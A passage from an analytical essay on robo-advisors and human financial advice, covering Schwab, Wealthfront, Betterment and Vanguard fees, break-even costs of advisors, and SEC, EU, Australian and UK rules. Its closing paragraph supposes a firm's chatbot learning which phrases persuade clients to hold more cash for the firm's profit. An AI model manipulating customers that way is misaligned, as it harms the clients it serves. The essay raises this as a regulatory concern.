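Schwab's version with human advisors, Intelligent Portfolios Premium, dated from 2019. Clients paid $300 upfront for planning, then $30 a month. In December 2025 Schwab disclosed that it would close this tier in the first quarter of 2026 and keep the basic version, which has no advisory fee and a $5,000 minimum.

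If the nurse had been a Schwab client, she could have had an automated portfolio without paying for advice, or added a human advisor for a price she could see on her bank statement. *Money Doctors* describes a similar choice. If many of Schwab's clients had been as anxious as the investors in that paper's model, the firm should have done good business selling them human advice.

They may still have wanted a human advisor. Schwab's spokesperson told InvestmentNews that the firm had expanded its other services since 2019, "giving clients more ways to access financial planning and manage income". Schwab employs many human advisors outside its robo-advisor. If the nurse could talk to one of them through another service, the subscription was redundant, and closing it moved the human work to another part of the firm.

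Mike Watson, who runs a division of Axos Financial that serves independent advisors, blamed the design. He said Schwab had made the robo-advisor the main point of contact, which turned the advisor into "a paid provider instead of a trusted partner". Watson's customers are human advisors, so he has a commercial interest in this explanation. But it fits *Money Doctors* fairly well, since a subscription to an advice line may not give clients a particular person to trust.

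There are at least two possible explanations for the closure. Either few clients would pay for a human once software was managing their money, or they would pay for one but wanted a closer relationship than the subscription offered. Schwab gave no client numbers when it explained the closure. It would help to know what share of its automated clients took the premium tier, and what those clients did when it closed. If nearly all of them stayed in the basic version and never called an advisor again, the human can't have mattered much to them. If they moved to Schwab's advisor-led services and paid more, the hybrid failed because it offered too little human contact.

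The survival of the basic version also doesn't show that clients will pay for software alone, because it has no advisory fee. It suggests only that Schwab found it worthwhile to keep offering automated portfolios without human advice, while dropping the version that combined low-cost software with a modestly priced human advisor.

JPMorgan had done the reverse two years earlier, closing an automated service while it kept its human advisors. Each firm removed one product among several. Both still had human advisors for clients who wanted a full relationship and something cheap for clients who did not. The two decisions therefore look more alike when compared by what each firm kept than by whether people or software won.

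### Whether human advisors won

Josh Brown, a financial commentator who runs Ritholtz Wealth Management, responded to Schwab's announcement with an article headlined "The war is over. Human advisors won". He isn't neutral, because his firm sells human advice. It managed about $6.5 billion at the time and had bought FutureAdvisor from BlackRock in 2023. His conclusion is also odd, because Schwab kept the software and dropped the human advisors.

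In his fuller remarks on LinkedIn, Brown wrote that "the robo-advice era is over", but he also described a continuum from Wealthfront to Wells Fargo, with every firm choosing its own balance between the fee and the amount of service. The record supports this much weaker claim better than the claim that humans had won, since Schwab, Betterment and Vanguard had all combined software with people in some form.

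Human advisors won the larger share of the money. Quartz pointed out in 2017 that robo-advisors managed little compared with the trillions in the rest of the industry. They also fell far short of the $2 trillion they were forecast to manage by 2020. But Wealthfront is strong evidence that clients will invest without a person to talk to.

Wealthfront listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange in the same month as Brown's article. It had over 1.3 million clients and $88.2 billion on its platform as of July 2025, or about $67,000 per client, according to Renaissance Capital's *Investing robo-advisor Wealthfront prices IPO at $14* (2025). The offering raised $485 million at $14 a share and valued the company at $2.6 billion. Existing shareholders sold 38% of the shares, so the company received only part of that money. In its first results after the listing, Wealthfront (2026) reported that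 it made a profit of $30.9 million in the three months to October 2025, which it did without human advisors.

The year that followed was mixed. The table combines Wealthfront's results for January and April with Sanders' figures for July.

| Quarter ending | Money on the platform | Of which investment accounts | Net profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $94.1 billion | $48.7 billion | −$133.7 million |
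| April 2026 | $96.6 billion | $51.7 billion | $12.8 million |
| July 2026 | $99.0 billion | $54.1 billion | $17.6 million |

The large loss in January came from $239 million of one-off costs for shares that employees received because of the listing. Without those costs the quarter would have been profitable. The April profit was about half that of a year earlier, again mainly because of share-based pay. Wealthfront's client numbers kept growing, from 1.42 million in January to 1.49 million in June, and the company reported more than 1.5 million by late August.

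Wealthfront's shares have fallen since its listing. The company bought back some of them between February and April at an average of $8.66, and Earnings Whispers' *WLTH Wealthfront Corporation* showed a price of $10.18, 27% below the listing price, ahead of the results due on December 9, 2026. The fall is a poor measure of what investors think of human advice, because about three-quarters of Wealthfront's revenue in the year to January came from cash accounts, whose profitability depends on interest rates.

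A robo-advisor's assets can also grow because markets rise, which doesn't show that clients want more of the service. Wealthfront's platform assets grew by about $14 billion in the year to January 2026, but only $6.7 billion of that came from net deposits (deposits minus withdrawals). Most of the rest came from rising markets. In the last quarter of that year, clients withdrew $360 million more than they deposited, even though money continued to move into investment accounts. The quarter to July was better for the advisory business, with $1.1 billion of net deposits, all of it in investments. Some of this was money that clients moved from their Wealthfront cash accounts.

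Not all of Wealthfront's 1.5 million clients have chosen a robo-advisor over a human. Many joined in 2023 and 2024, when interest rates were at their peak and its cash account was especially attractive. Wealthfront's chief executive, David Fortunato, said these clients had been slower to adopt its investment products and had also invested through other brokerages. Someone who keeps emergency savings at Wealthfront and retirement money with a human advisor counts as a client of both.

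The future of human advice may depend on whether clients leave robo-advisors as they grow richer. A client may be content with an app at $50,000 but want a person at $500,000, when she has more tax to pay and more to lose. Wealthfront's own figures suggest that some clients stay. It followed its millennial clients, born from 1981 to 1996, and found that their average balance rose from $40,000 in January 2021 to $116,000 in January 2026. The number with more than $1 million on the platform increased by over 500%.

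But Wealthfront left out anyone who had closed their account by the end of the five years. If the richest clients had left for human advisors, the average would not include them. Settling the question would require knowing what share of clients left at each level of wealth, and where they went.

Wealthfront's survival shows that enough people are willing to invest without a human advisor, at about 0.25% a year, to support at least one large firm for fifteen years. We can't tell how many of them would have paid for a human advisor, because Wealthfront never offered one. We also can't tell from the size of Vanguard's hybrid service how many of its clients would have been just as happy with the software alone. Clients of both firms chose a whole package, including a brand, a price and a set of funds, and whether it came with an advisor was only one part of that choice.

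We can't tell from the totals how clients behaved in a crisis either. Quartz warned in 2017 that nobody knew how robo-advisors would hold up in a market panic. Wealthfront's total grew from $11 billion to $50 billion between early 2019 and 2023, a period that included the crash of March 2020 and the falls of 2022. A strong version of algorithm aversion would suggest that clients would leave en masse, and Wealthfront's clearly did not. Still, a frightened client could have moved from shares into Wealthfront's cash account without reducing the total.

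The most recent large entrant appears to be following Betterment's path. Robinhood, a trading app that already had many customers, launched an automated service called Robinhood Strategies in 2025, also at 0.25% a year. The service passed $1 billion within seven months, more than twelve times what Wealthfront had gathered in its first year. This is further evidence that firms can sell software to people who already know them, although JPMorgan and Goldman were well known too. By October 2025, Robinhood's chief investment officer, Steph Guild, had told InvestmentNews that the company envisioned a hybrid with human advisors.

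## What it costs to add a human, and which clients pay for it

If Robinhood adds human advisors, it will have to decide what to charge for them and which clients may call. An hour of an advisor's time costs a firm about the same whether the client has $50,000 or $5 million, but most firms charge a percentage of the balance. A call that is very profitable with a large account can therefore lose money with a small one.

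### Current prices

The table gives prices for accounts in index funds, before the cost of the funds.

| Service | Annual fee | Minimum | Human advisor | Fee on $50,000 | Fee on $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwab Intelligent Portfolios | None | $5,000 | None | $0 | $0 |
| Vanguard Digital Advisor | About 0.15% | $100 | None | $75 | $750 |
| Wealthfront | 0.25% | $500 | None | $125 | $1,250 |
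| Betterment Digital | 0.25% | None | None | $125 | $1,250 |
| Vanguard Personal Advisor | About 0.30% | $50,000 | Shared team, or a named advisor from $500,000 | $150 | $1,500 |
| Betterment Premium | 0.65% | $100,000 | Shared team | Not available | $3,250 |
| Schwab's hybrid (closed in 2026) | $360, plus $300 at the start | $25,000 | Certified planner | $360 | $360 |
| Typical human advisor | About 1% | Often $1 million | Usually a named advisor | $500, if one accepts her | $5,000 |

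Vanguard (2026) quotes a gross fee of 0.20% for Digital Advisor, its pure robo-advisor, and 0.35% for Personal Advisor, its hybrid. It subtracts what it earns from its own funds in the account, which leaves net fees of about 0.15% and 0.30%. *Vanguard Digital Advisor Review 2026* (Sham, 2025) lists a $100 minimum for Digital Advisor, and the comparison site Wealthvieu lists a $25,000 minimum for Schwab's hybrid. Vanguard takes its 1% figure for the typical human advisor's fee from a 2024 survey by Kitces, which publishes research for financial advisors.

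Many hybrid clients share their advisors with other clients. At Vanguard, clients with less than $500,000 get a team and those with more get a dedicated advisor, according to NerdWallet's *Wealthfront vs. Vanguard Personal Advisor*. Getting a dedicated advisor takes a larger balance but doesn't raise the percentage fee. Betterment gives Premium clients access to a team of certified financial planners.

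A Vanguard client with $60,000 can get a plan and an explanation from the team, but she may speak to somebody new each time. She would need at least $500,000 for the relationship with one trusted person that *Money Doctors* describes.

### The price of the human part

Subtracting a firm's fee for its purely automated service from its fee for the hybrid gives an estimate of the price of the human. Betterment's *How inexpensive is automated investing?* splits its 0.65% hybrid fee into a 0.25% base fee and 0.40% for Premium, which also includes a few benefits besides access to human advisors. The 0.40% applies only to the first $1 million, so no client pays more than $4,000 a year for it.

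| Client's balance | Extra at Vanguard | Extra at Betterment | Extra at Schwab, until 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $75 | Not available | $360 |
| $100,000 | $150 | $400 | $360 |
| $500,000 | $750 | $2,000 | $360 |
| $1 million | $1,500 | $4,000 | $360 |

Software has not made human advice cheaper. When Betterment introduced its tiers in 2017, clients with at least $100,000 could pay 0.40% in total for one call a year with a planner, and those with at least $250,000 could pay 0.50% for unlimited calls. By 2021 the tier with human advice cost 0.40%, according to Investormint's *Betterment Review 2021*. For a client with $250,000, human advice added $625 a year in 2017 (with unlimited calls), $375 in 2021 and $1,000 in 2026. The minimum balance for unlimited access fell over the same period, so clients with less money could get it, but at a higher rate.

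*The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) covers clients who joined Vanguard's hybrid service between 2015 and 2017, when it charged 0.30% on the first $5 million and less above that. A decade later, most clients still pay about 0.30%, but a client whose $200,000 has since doubled now pays twice as much in dollars for the same access.

### The smallest balance that pays for an advisor

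Suppose an advisor costs a firm C dollars a year and serves N clients, each of whom pays an extra fee e for access to her. The firm breaks even on a client whose balance is

B = C / (N × e)

The firms don't publish what an advisor costs them or how many clients each one serves, so these figures are illustrative. If an advisor costs $200,000 a year, including benefits, office and supervision, and serves 250 clients, each client costs the firm $800 a year. An extra fee of 0.30% covers that if the client's balance is at least about $267,000.

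Whether 0.30% is the right figure depends on what the client would have done otherwise. All the investors Rossi and Utkus studied had previously managed their own money at Vanguard, so the whole 0.30% was new revenue. A client who would otherwise have used Digital Advisor brings in only an extra 0.15%, so her balance would have to be $533,000 for the firm to break even. The break-even balance is $200,000 at Betterment's 0.40%, and $107,000 with a traditional advisor, who charges about 0.75 points more than Wealthfront.

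If the advisor works 1,800 hours a year, each hour costs about $111. At a fee of 0.30%, a client needs about $37,000 in her account for every hour of the advisor's time she uses each year. The fee on the nurse's $50,000 covers about an hour and twenty minutes.

Most clients of Vanguard's hybrid were well above the line. Rossi and Utkus report a median portfolio of $407,652, which yields about $1,220 a year in fees at 0.30%, or about one and a half times the illustrative cost. Wealthfront's clients were far below the line. They had an average of about $67,000 each in July 2025, which would yield $200 at the same rate, and only if Wealthfront charged for their cash as well. The typical client had even less than that average. According to Wealthfront's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2025), about 180,000 of its 1.3 million clients had at least $100,000, so about 86% would not have met Betterment's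 minimum for Premium.

Vanguard and Betterment both accept clients below these break-even points. The hybrid service brings in $150 a year from a client with Vanguard's $50,000 minimum, so an advisor would need more than 1,300 such clients to cover her cost. At Betterment's minimum she would need 500. A shared team lets each advisor serve more clients, because whoever is free can take the next call and many clients rarely phone. Fees from richer clients can also make up the shortfall on poorer ones, since only the average balance has to be high enough to cover the cost, and some small accounts grow.

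Schwab instead charged a flat $30 a month, even to a client with $1 million. That came to $360 a year, less than half of the $800 cost. Schwab would have needed about 550 clients per advisor to break even, unless the $300 initial fee made up the difference or the subscription brought in other business.

### Cash and the cost of finding clients

A low advisory fee may not even pay for the software and the advertising. Wealthfront's main source of income has been its cash accounts, which pass clients' deposits on to as many as 32 partner banks. The deposits earn interest and have federal deposit insurance, and Wealthfront earns a fee on the balances. Cash made up 53% of the money on its platform in July 2025, according to Renaissance Capital's *Investing robo-advisor Wealthfront sets terms for $450 million IPO* (2025).

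Wealthfront also earns a higher average rate on clients' cash than on their investments, 0.58% a year compared with 0.21% in the quarter to April 2026. If the nurse keeps $50,000 in her portfolio and $40,000 in cash, Wealthfront charges her $125 a year for the advice and, at that average rate, makes $232 from the cash.

The same results suggest that, over a full year at that quarter's pace, Wealthfront would take in roughly $248 from the average client, with $72 from investment advice and $174 from cash. It would spend about $11 per client on operations and support. A human at $800 would cost more than three times the revenue from that client.

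Other firms earn income from clients' cash. Betterment charges no account fee on cash, but its partner banks pay it instead. Schwab keeps part of each client's free portfolio in cash, which earns it money and later led to an SEC penalty. These arrangements make automated advice look cheaper to provide than it is, and they make its funding depend on interest rates. Wealthfront (2026) reported a rate on cash of 0.54% by the end of May. In the following quarter, its assets were up 12% from a year earlier but its revenue was up only 1%, partly because of weaker cash fees, according to Insider Monkey's *Wealthfront (WLTH) Tops $100 Billion in Platform Assets*.

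Finding clients is expensive too. Bain & Company's *Robo Advice Has Stalled, but Wealth Technologies Still Hold Promise*, written around 2019, attributed the industry's disappointing growth partly to low assets and fees per client and acquisition costs that stayed high. It also argued that lower- and middle-income households had too little money for banks to recover the cost of acquiring or serving them.

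Wealthfront's accounts allow a rough estimate of this cost. The company spent $11.2 million on marketing in the quarter to April 2026. Crowdfund Insider's *Wealthfront Reports Latest Financial Results, Highlighting Steady Business Growth* puts its client count in January at 1.42 million. The count then rose to 1.458 million, so Wealthfront spent about $300 per net new client. Some new clients replaced those who left, so the cost per new client was lower, at roughly $200 if clients left at the earlier rate of about 5% a year.

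At $72 a year, revenue from advice alone would take nearly three years to cover $200. For a client with $5,000, who pays $12.50 a year, it would take sixteen years. Wealthfront's cost of acquiring clients is probably low for the industry, because existing clients referred more than half of its new ones in the two years to January 2025. It has also had more visitors through recommendations from large language models.

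Betterment has charged small accounts a flat $5 a month, unless the household has at least $24,000 or deposits at least $200 a month. That $60 a year is 0.25% of a $24,000 balance but 1% of a $6,000 balance. Below $6,000, a client on the flat fee has no human advisor but pays a higher percentage than a typical human advisor charges.

### Whether need or balance decides

Vanguard's chief executive, Salim Ramji, says that "advice is increasingly becoming a luxury service" and doesn't think it should be. Vanguard estimates that only one in five Americans works with a fee-based advisor. The estimate is rough because it assumes that 30% of people have an advisor and that the 75% of advisors who charge fees serve a proportionate share of them. Vanguard also has a commercial interest in the issue, since it sells a cheaper service. But Ramji's remark raises the question of whether people get human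 advisors because they need them or because they have enough money invested to pay for them.

The eligibility rules support the second explanation. Vanguard sorts clients by assets, with thresholds at $50,000, $500,000, $1 million and $5 million, and Betterment requires $100,000. If the nurse inherits a third of a farm, her $50,000 qualifies her for Vanguard's pool of advisors but not Betterment's. A man with $600,000 in one index fund and no questions qualifies for his own advisor at Vanguard.

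A client's account balance tracks need to some extent. Vanguard offers clients with more than $1 million help with trusts, tax and philanthropy, and few people with $20,000 have a trust. But somebody with $20,000 may badly need to know whether to pay off a credit card before investing. And a Vanguard client gets a dedicated advisor when her account grows from $499,000 to $501,000, even though her life is no more complicated than before.

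Betterment also provides some human help at no extra charge. Its ordinary support staff aren't licensed to give financial advice, but anyone thinking of moving $20,000 or more to Betterment can talk to a licensed "concierge" team for free. This conversation can pay for itself because it helps Betterment win clients. However, a client who already has $90,000 there and wants help with a retirement plan doesn't qualify for Premium.

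Schwab's subscription came closest to selling advice based on need, because everyone above the minimum paid the same price. But that price was much easier for richer clients to justify. The $360 annual fee was 1.44% of savings for a client with $25,000, or 2.64% in the first year with the planning fee included, and 0.036% for a client with $1 million.

Wealthfront is the best evidence that a large balance isn't enough to get a client a human advisor. It chose not to offer human advisors, though it could apparently have afforded them for its richest clients. In July 2025, it had over 10,000 clients with at least $1 million on its platform. At 250 clients per advisor, it could have served them all with 40 advisors for $8 million a year. If only half of their money was invested, an extra annual fee of 0.30% on that half would have brought in at least $15 million a year.

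According to Wealthfront, these clients prefer software to human advisors no matter how wealthy they are, and clients with more than $100,000 stay at a higher rate than those with less. But Wealthfront counts a client as lost only when all her accounts are empty, so a client who moves her portfolio to a human advisor but leaves money in another account still counts as retained. People who wanted a human advisor may also never have joined Wealthfront.

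Vanguard clients with at least $50,000 can choose either a hybrid service, which includes a human advisor, or the automated Digital Advisor. The hybrid managed $456 billion in June 2026, about four times as much as in early 2019, while Digital Advisor managed $31 billion. The hybrid's total overstates how many people prefer a human, because the service is older and excludes the smallest accounts, and Vanguard steers clients towards it once they reach $50,000. Still, many clients with $500,000 evidently keep the human advisor, although switching to Digital Advisor would save them about $750 a year.

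Clients therefore seem to need a large enough balance to be offered a human advisor, and those who qualify use one if they prefer to. We can't learn from this how many people with small balances would benefit from an advisor, because hardly anyone offers them one at a price they could sensibly pay.

### If AI let each advisor serve more clients

If AI wrote an advisor's notes, prepared her meetings and drafted her plans, N in the formula would rise and the break-even balance would fall in proportion. The table uses the same illustrative $200,000 cost, 1,800 hours and 0.30% fee.

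| Clients per advisor | Cost per client | Smallest balance | Advisor's time per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | $800 | $267,000 | 7.2 hours |
| 500 | $400 | $133,000 | 3.6 hours |
| 1,000 | $200 | $67,000 | 1.8 hours |
| 2,000 | $100 | $33,000 | 54 minutes |

If each advisor served 1,000 clients, Wealthfront's average client could just about cover her share of the advisor's cost, provided that the fee applied to her cash as well as her investments. If the fee applied only to her investments of about $31,500, each advisor would need about 2,100 clients to cover the cost.

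The time an advisor spends talking to clients limits how far AI can lower the smallest balance. Suppose two of the original 7.2 hours are spent talking to the client and AI takes over everything else. The advisor can then serve 900 clients, and the smallest balance is $74,000. To get much below that, she must talk less to each client, or the AI must do some of the explaining and reassuring.

But AI that explains things well would also give clients less reason to pay extra for a person. If the caseload tripled to 750 while the extra fee fell from 0.30% to 0.10%, the smallest balance that covers an advisor's cost would still be $267,000. That cost might also rise if only the clients with the hardest problems still called.

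Wealthfront seems more interested in doing without human advisors. Fortunato, its chief executive, told analysts in June 2026 that the company had long aimed to match or beat human advice with technology and was starting to test AI tools with clients. Firms that keep their advisors may not pass the savings on to clients. Vanguard has charged about the same rate for its hybrid for a decade, and Betterment's extra charge for human advice is higher than it was in 2017.

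## What regulators required people to do

Wealthfront could operate without human advisors only because US regulators allowed it. Regulators can require a qualified person to review each recommendation before the client receives it, or require people to supervise the algorithm by testing it, monitoring it and correcting its errors. They can also hold someone liable when the advice goes wrong and let the firm decide how to prevent that.

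The choice greatly affects the number of jobs. Suppose a firm has a million clients and its software makes each client one new recommendation a year. If somebody had to spend 15 minutes reviewing every recommendation, the firm would need about 140 full-time reviewers. A team of ten might instead supervise the algorithm, and the team would hardly have to grow if the number of clients doubled. Liability by itself creates no jobs, because a company can pay a penalty without employing any advisors.

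### Fiduciary duty and the 2017 guidance

In the US, a robo-advisor is normally a registered investment adviser under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which makes the firm a fiduciary. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides the fiduciary duty into two parts. Under the duty of care, the firm must give advice in the client's best interest, based on the client's objectives. Under the duty of loyalty, it must eliminate its conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

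Neither the Act nor the SEC's rules define the duty in detail. Some commenters on the draft interpretation wanted the SEC to make it a formal rule. The SEC declined because it thought broad principles let firms meet the standard in ways that suited their own services. This helped robo-advisors, because the duty requires the nurse's adviser to give her advice that is in her best interest but doesn't specify whether a person or a program has to work it out. The SEC enforces the duty through the Act's antifraud provisions. Under the provision it uses most against robo-advisors, it only has to show negligence, not intent.

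Some lawyers doubted that software could meet this standard. Strzelczyk argued that robo-advisors cannot act as fiduciaries, mainly because they don't analyse each client's portfolio individually, as traditional advisors do. If the SEC had agreed, firms would probably have needed people to look at every account, and Wealthfront could not have existed in its present form. The objection depends on human advisors tailoring their advice, which the Canadian study by Foerster and colleagues gives some reason to doubt. It is stronger for facts that a questionnaire doesn't cover, such as the house the nurse hopes to buy in two years.

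The SEC's staff took the more permissive view, accepting in their February 2017 guidance that robo-advisors may meet their obligations by "a variety of means" (Shearman & Sterling, *US SEC Issues Guidance Update and Investor Bulletin on Robo Advisers*). The guidance was not binding, and the SEC (2017) announced it as a set of suggestions. Debevoise & Plimpton's *SEC Issues Guidance for Robo-Advisers* (2017) identifies its three main subjects as disclosure, suitability and compliance programmes.

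The staff wanted firms to tell clients how much people were involved in managing their accounts. A firm didn't have to assign anyone to monitor an account, as long as it told the client that there might be nobody monitoring it.

On suitability, SEC staff focused on the client questionnaire. Gunster's *In Robo-Advisers You Trust* lists what they asked firms to consider. The questions should gather enough information for the firm to conclude that its initial recommendation and later advice suit the client. They should also be clear, with pop-up explanations or examples where necessary. Firms should address inconsistent answers, for example by having the software alert the client or flag the answers for the firm to follow up. A person could do that follow-up, but the guidance didn't require it. In its bulletin for investors, the SEC warned that clients would often have to update their own information.

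The rules call for people most clearly in compliance. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *PwC Discusses SEC's Increased Scrutiny of Robo-Advisers* (2017) explains that all registered advisers must assess the particular risks of their business and adopt a compliance programme that addresses them. Debevoise & Plimpton note that SEC staff expected a robo-advisor's programme to cover how the firm develops, implements and monitors its algorithms. The SEC's compliance rule also requires every registered adviser to appoint an individual as chief compliance officer, so even a firm with no human advisors needs at least one person in compliance.

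### An exemption that stops staff from giving advice

One US rule goes further and forbids human advice. Advisers with less than $100 million under management generally register with the states, while larger ones register with the SEC. A small website with a few clients in each of a dozen states might have to register in all of them, so in 2002 the SEC created an exemption that lets small advisers register with it if they give their advice through an interactive website rather than a person.

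The SEC's *Exemption for Certain Investment Advisers Operating Through the Internet* (2024) tightened the exemption's conditions. Software must generate the advice, using personal information each client supplies through the website or app. The firm's staff may not generate, modify or otherwise provide client-specific advice. They may fix technical problems, collect feedback, and explain how the algorithm was developed or works, by phone, email or live chat.

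Suppose the nurse signs up with a small firm that relies on this exemption. She phones to ask why her risk score is so low, and an employee explains that the software lowers the score when answers conflict. Then she mentions the house. The employee is not allowed to tell her to keep the deposit out of shares, although that is probably the most useful advice she could get. He could presumably show her where to enter a new goal on the website and let the software make the recommendation.

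The original exemption allowed a little human advice, because a firm could advise up to 14 clients a year by other means. The 2024 amendment removed this allowance, and firms had to comply by March 31, 2025. One anonymous commenter objected that people could no longer improve the quality and reliability of automated advice. The SEC replied that staff could still help clients use the website and understand the algorithm, and that the exemption was never meant to permit more human interaction than that.

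The SEC wanted to stop firms from using a narrow exemption to avoid state regulation, not to protect clients from human advisors. When its examiners looked at firms claiming the exemption, they found that nearly half were ineligible. Some had no interactive website, and others had staff who gave clients financial planning outside the website. A firm that wants to employ human advisors can register on some other basis, but a start-up may then have to register with as many as 14 states, depending on where its clients live. A small robo-advisor could therefore lose its federal registration by hiring its first human advisor.

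The exemption's direct effect on jobs must be tiny. In June 2023, 261 firms relied exclusively on it, and together they managed $1.09 billion, or 0.001% of the money at SEC-registered advisers. That is about $4.2 million each, on which a 0.25% fee would bring in roughly $10,000 a year. Betterment and Wealthfront are far above the $100 million threshold, so they can register in the ordinary way and employ any number of advisors, including none. Still, the exemption shows that US regulators had accepted personalised advice without a human advisor by 2002, six years before Jon Stein founded Betterment.

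### What failed at Wealthfront, Schwab and Betterment

The SEC brought its first enforcement actions against robo-advisors in December 2018, including one against Wealthfront. In a published paper about its tax-loss harvesting, the company had stated that it monitored all the accounts it managed for a client to avoid wash sales (repurchases that postpone the tax deduction). According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), this was false from October 2012 to mid-May 2016. Wealthfront hadn't programmed its software to do this monitoring, and wash sales could happen when the software rebalanced a portfolio or a client directed a transaction.

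At least 31% of the accounts enrolled in tax-loss harvesting had wash sales, though these made up only about 2.3% of the losses that Wealthfront harvested between 2014 and 2016. The SEC fined the company $250,000. It also objected that Wealthfront had retweeted praise from its own employees and investors without disclosing their interest, and had paid bloggers about $97,000 for client referrals without the required disclosures.

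Wealthfront had no adequate written procedure for checking that its paper matched what its software did. One employee who understood both the paper and the code could have found the mismatch for every client at once, without reviewing each client's recommendations.

Schwab's case was much larger, and the software appears to have worked as Schwab intended. The firm kept part of each client's portfolio in cash, from which its affiliated bank earned interest. It told clients that it set the amount through a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". But its own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would lower clients' returns without lowering their risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients About Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, including about $52 million in improper gains and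 interest and a $135 million penalty. In its *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC* (2022), the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and said it had addressed the matters years earlier.

Clients had less success when they sued Schwab themselves. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M Over Misleading No Hidden Fee Ads* (2022) reports that, days before the settlement, a federal judge in California dismissed a class action accusing the firm of breaching its fiduciary duty by putting too much of clients' money into cash. In *Transamerica v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients may sue under the Advisers Act to cancel an advisory contract and recover fees, but not for damages. They may have other claims under state law. These limits weaken the idea that clients trust an adviser because they can sue it. The nurse may depend more on the SEC than on a lawsuit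 to hold her adviser accountable.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) gives the most detail on how firms supervise their algorithms. It describes several problems with tax-loss harvesting.

| Problem | When it lasted | Clients or accounts that lost out | Potential tax benefits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software scanned accounts every other day, while some materials still promised daily scans | January 2016 to April 2019 | About 25,000 | $1.9 million |
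| Betterment didn't disclose limits on harvesting for clients who combined its portfolio with another manager's | September 2017 to January 2019 | At least 3,200 | $1.0 million |
| Two coding errors switched harvesting off for clients who had turned it on | November 2015 to January 2019 | At least 700 | $1.1 million |

Betterment deliberately changed its scanning in response to limits on trading volume, but it did not notify clients or analyse how the change might affect them. The change cost each affected client about $76 on average. The coding errors hurt far fewer people but cost them about $1,570 each.

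Betterment found both coding errors through questions from people outside the company. One error lasted nearly three years, until an outside investment adviser with clients on the platform asked about it. Betterment discovered the other after more than two and a half years, when a client asked. It fixed that error but didn't tell the other affected clients because it wrongly concluded that the error hadn't harmed them. This is some evidence that it helps to have people looking at individual accounts, whether or not they work for the robo-advisor. If someone had thought to write an automatic check comparing the accounts enrolled in harvesting with the accounts scanned, it could have found both errors much sooner.

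Betterment had people whose job was to prevent such problems. In July 2017 it adopted a policy that required its chief compliance officer, or a delegate, to evaluate whether software changes needed new disclosures. But until April 2021 it lacked adequate procedures to ensure that the compliance staff who reviewed disclosures talked to the engineers who changed the algorithms. It then introduced an annual review involving both groups and gave its engineers more detailed guidance on when to consult legal and compliance staff.

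Betterment paid a $9 million penalty, more than twice what clients had lost, without admitting or denying the findings. The money went into a fund to compensate affected customers, according to the company's announcement.

In all three cases the SEC charged companies rather than any engineer, compliance officer or executive. It did not order the companies to hire human advisors or review recommendations one by one. Wealthfront had to send its clients a copy of the order, and two of the Schwab subsidiaries had to hire an independent consultant to review their policies on disclosure and marketing. These orders may reflect what the SEC can prove more than what harms clients most, because it is much easier to show that a published statement is false than that a portfolio was wrong for a particular client.

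### Rules in the EU, Australia and the UK

EU law is more specific about what an adviser must find out. Before a firm recommends an investment or manages a portfolio, it must assess whether the investment suits the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives, including the client's tolerance for risk and ability to bear losses. Under a regulation that took effect in 2018, using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for this assessment.

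The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, added guidelines on the people behind the software. Staff who help define an algorithm should understand the reasoning, risks and rules behind it and be able to review the advice it produces, which is a much lighter requirement than reviewing all of it. ESMA also expects firms to explain how far people are involved and whether and how clients can ask to speak to one, but it apparently allows firms not to offer that option.

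Australia had adopted a similar approach in 2016. In Regulatory Guide 255, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission told firms that at least one person in the business should understand the technology and the algorithms. That person needn't know how to read the code, but should understand the rationale and the risks. Firms should also have people who can review the advice, a documented plan for testing the algorithms, and a way to suspend the service if they find an error. Australian law normally places the duty to act in a client's best interests on the individual who gives the advice. When a computer program gives the advice, the law treats the firm offering the program as the adviser.

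The UK's newest rules let firms do less individual assessment. Since April 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial advice, has allowed authorised firms to offer "targeted support". A firm defines a group of customers with common characteristics and prepares a suggestion that it reasonably expects to leave them better off.

Suppose a British nurse has £50,000 in a savings account and no expensive debts. Her bank might put her in a group of customers who hold a lot of cash, and suggest a particular fund. Under the older rules, the bank would generally have had to assess her individual circumstances before recommending a specific investment. With targeted support, it doesn't have to work out whether the fund is the best choice for her, but it must make clear that it hasn't given her fully individual advice. The bank can do all of this in an app without anyone talking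 to her, though people have to design the groups, approve the suggestions and check the results.

The table compares the rules.

| Rules | Must a person review each recommendation? | Who supervises the algorithm? | Who answers for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fiduciary duty and 2017 guidance | No | The firm, through its compliance programme | The firm |
| US exemption for internet advisers | No, and staff may not change a recommendation | The firm, through its compliance programme | The firm |
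| EU suitability rules and ESMA guidelines | No | Staff who understand the algorithm and can review its advice | The firm |
| Australia's Regulatory Guide 255 | No | At least one person who understands the algorithm, with documented testing | The firm |
| UK targeted support | No | The firm, which designs the groups and monitors the results | The firm, and possibly a senior manager |

The UK comes closest to requiring a person to answer for an algorithm's advice. Financial firms there must make named senior managers responsible for particular areas of the business, and the FCA can take action against those managers personally if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. This gives a few executives a strong reason to care about the algorithm, but it creates no work for human advisors.

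### Advice generated by AI

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have required brokers and advisers to evaluate the conflicts of interest that arose when they used AI and predictive data analytics with investors (Swan and Appelman, 2025, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*). The SEC was worried that firms would use this technology to influence investors' behaviour in ways that benefited the firm at the investor's expense.

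Wealthfront earns a higher rate on clients' cash than on their investments, a conflict of interest that might concern a regulator. If a chatbot at such a firm learned from millions of conversations which phrases persuade clients to hold more cash, it could raise the firm's income without anyone deciding to mislead clients.

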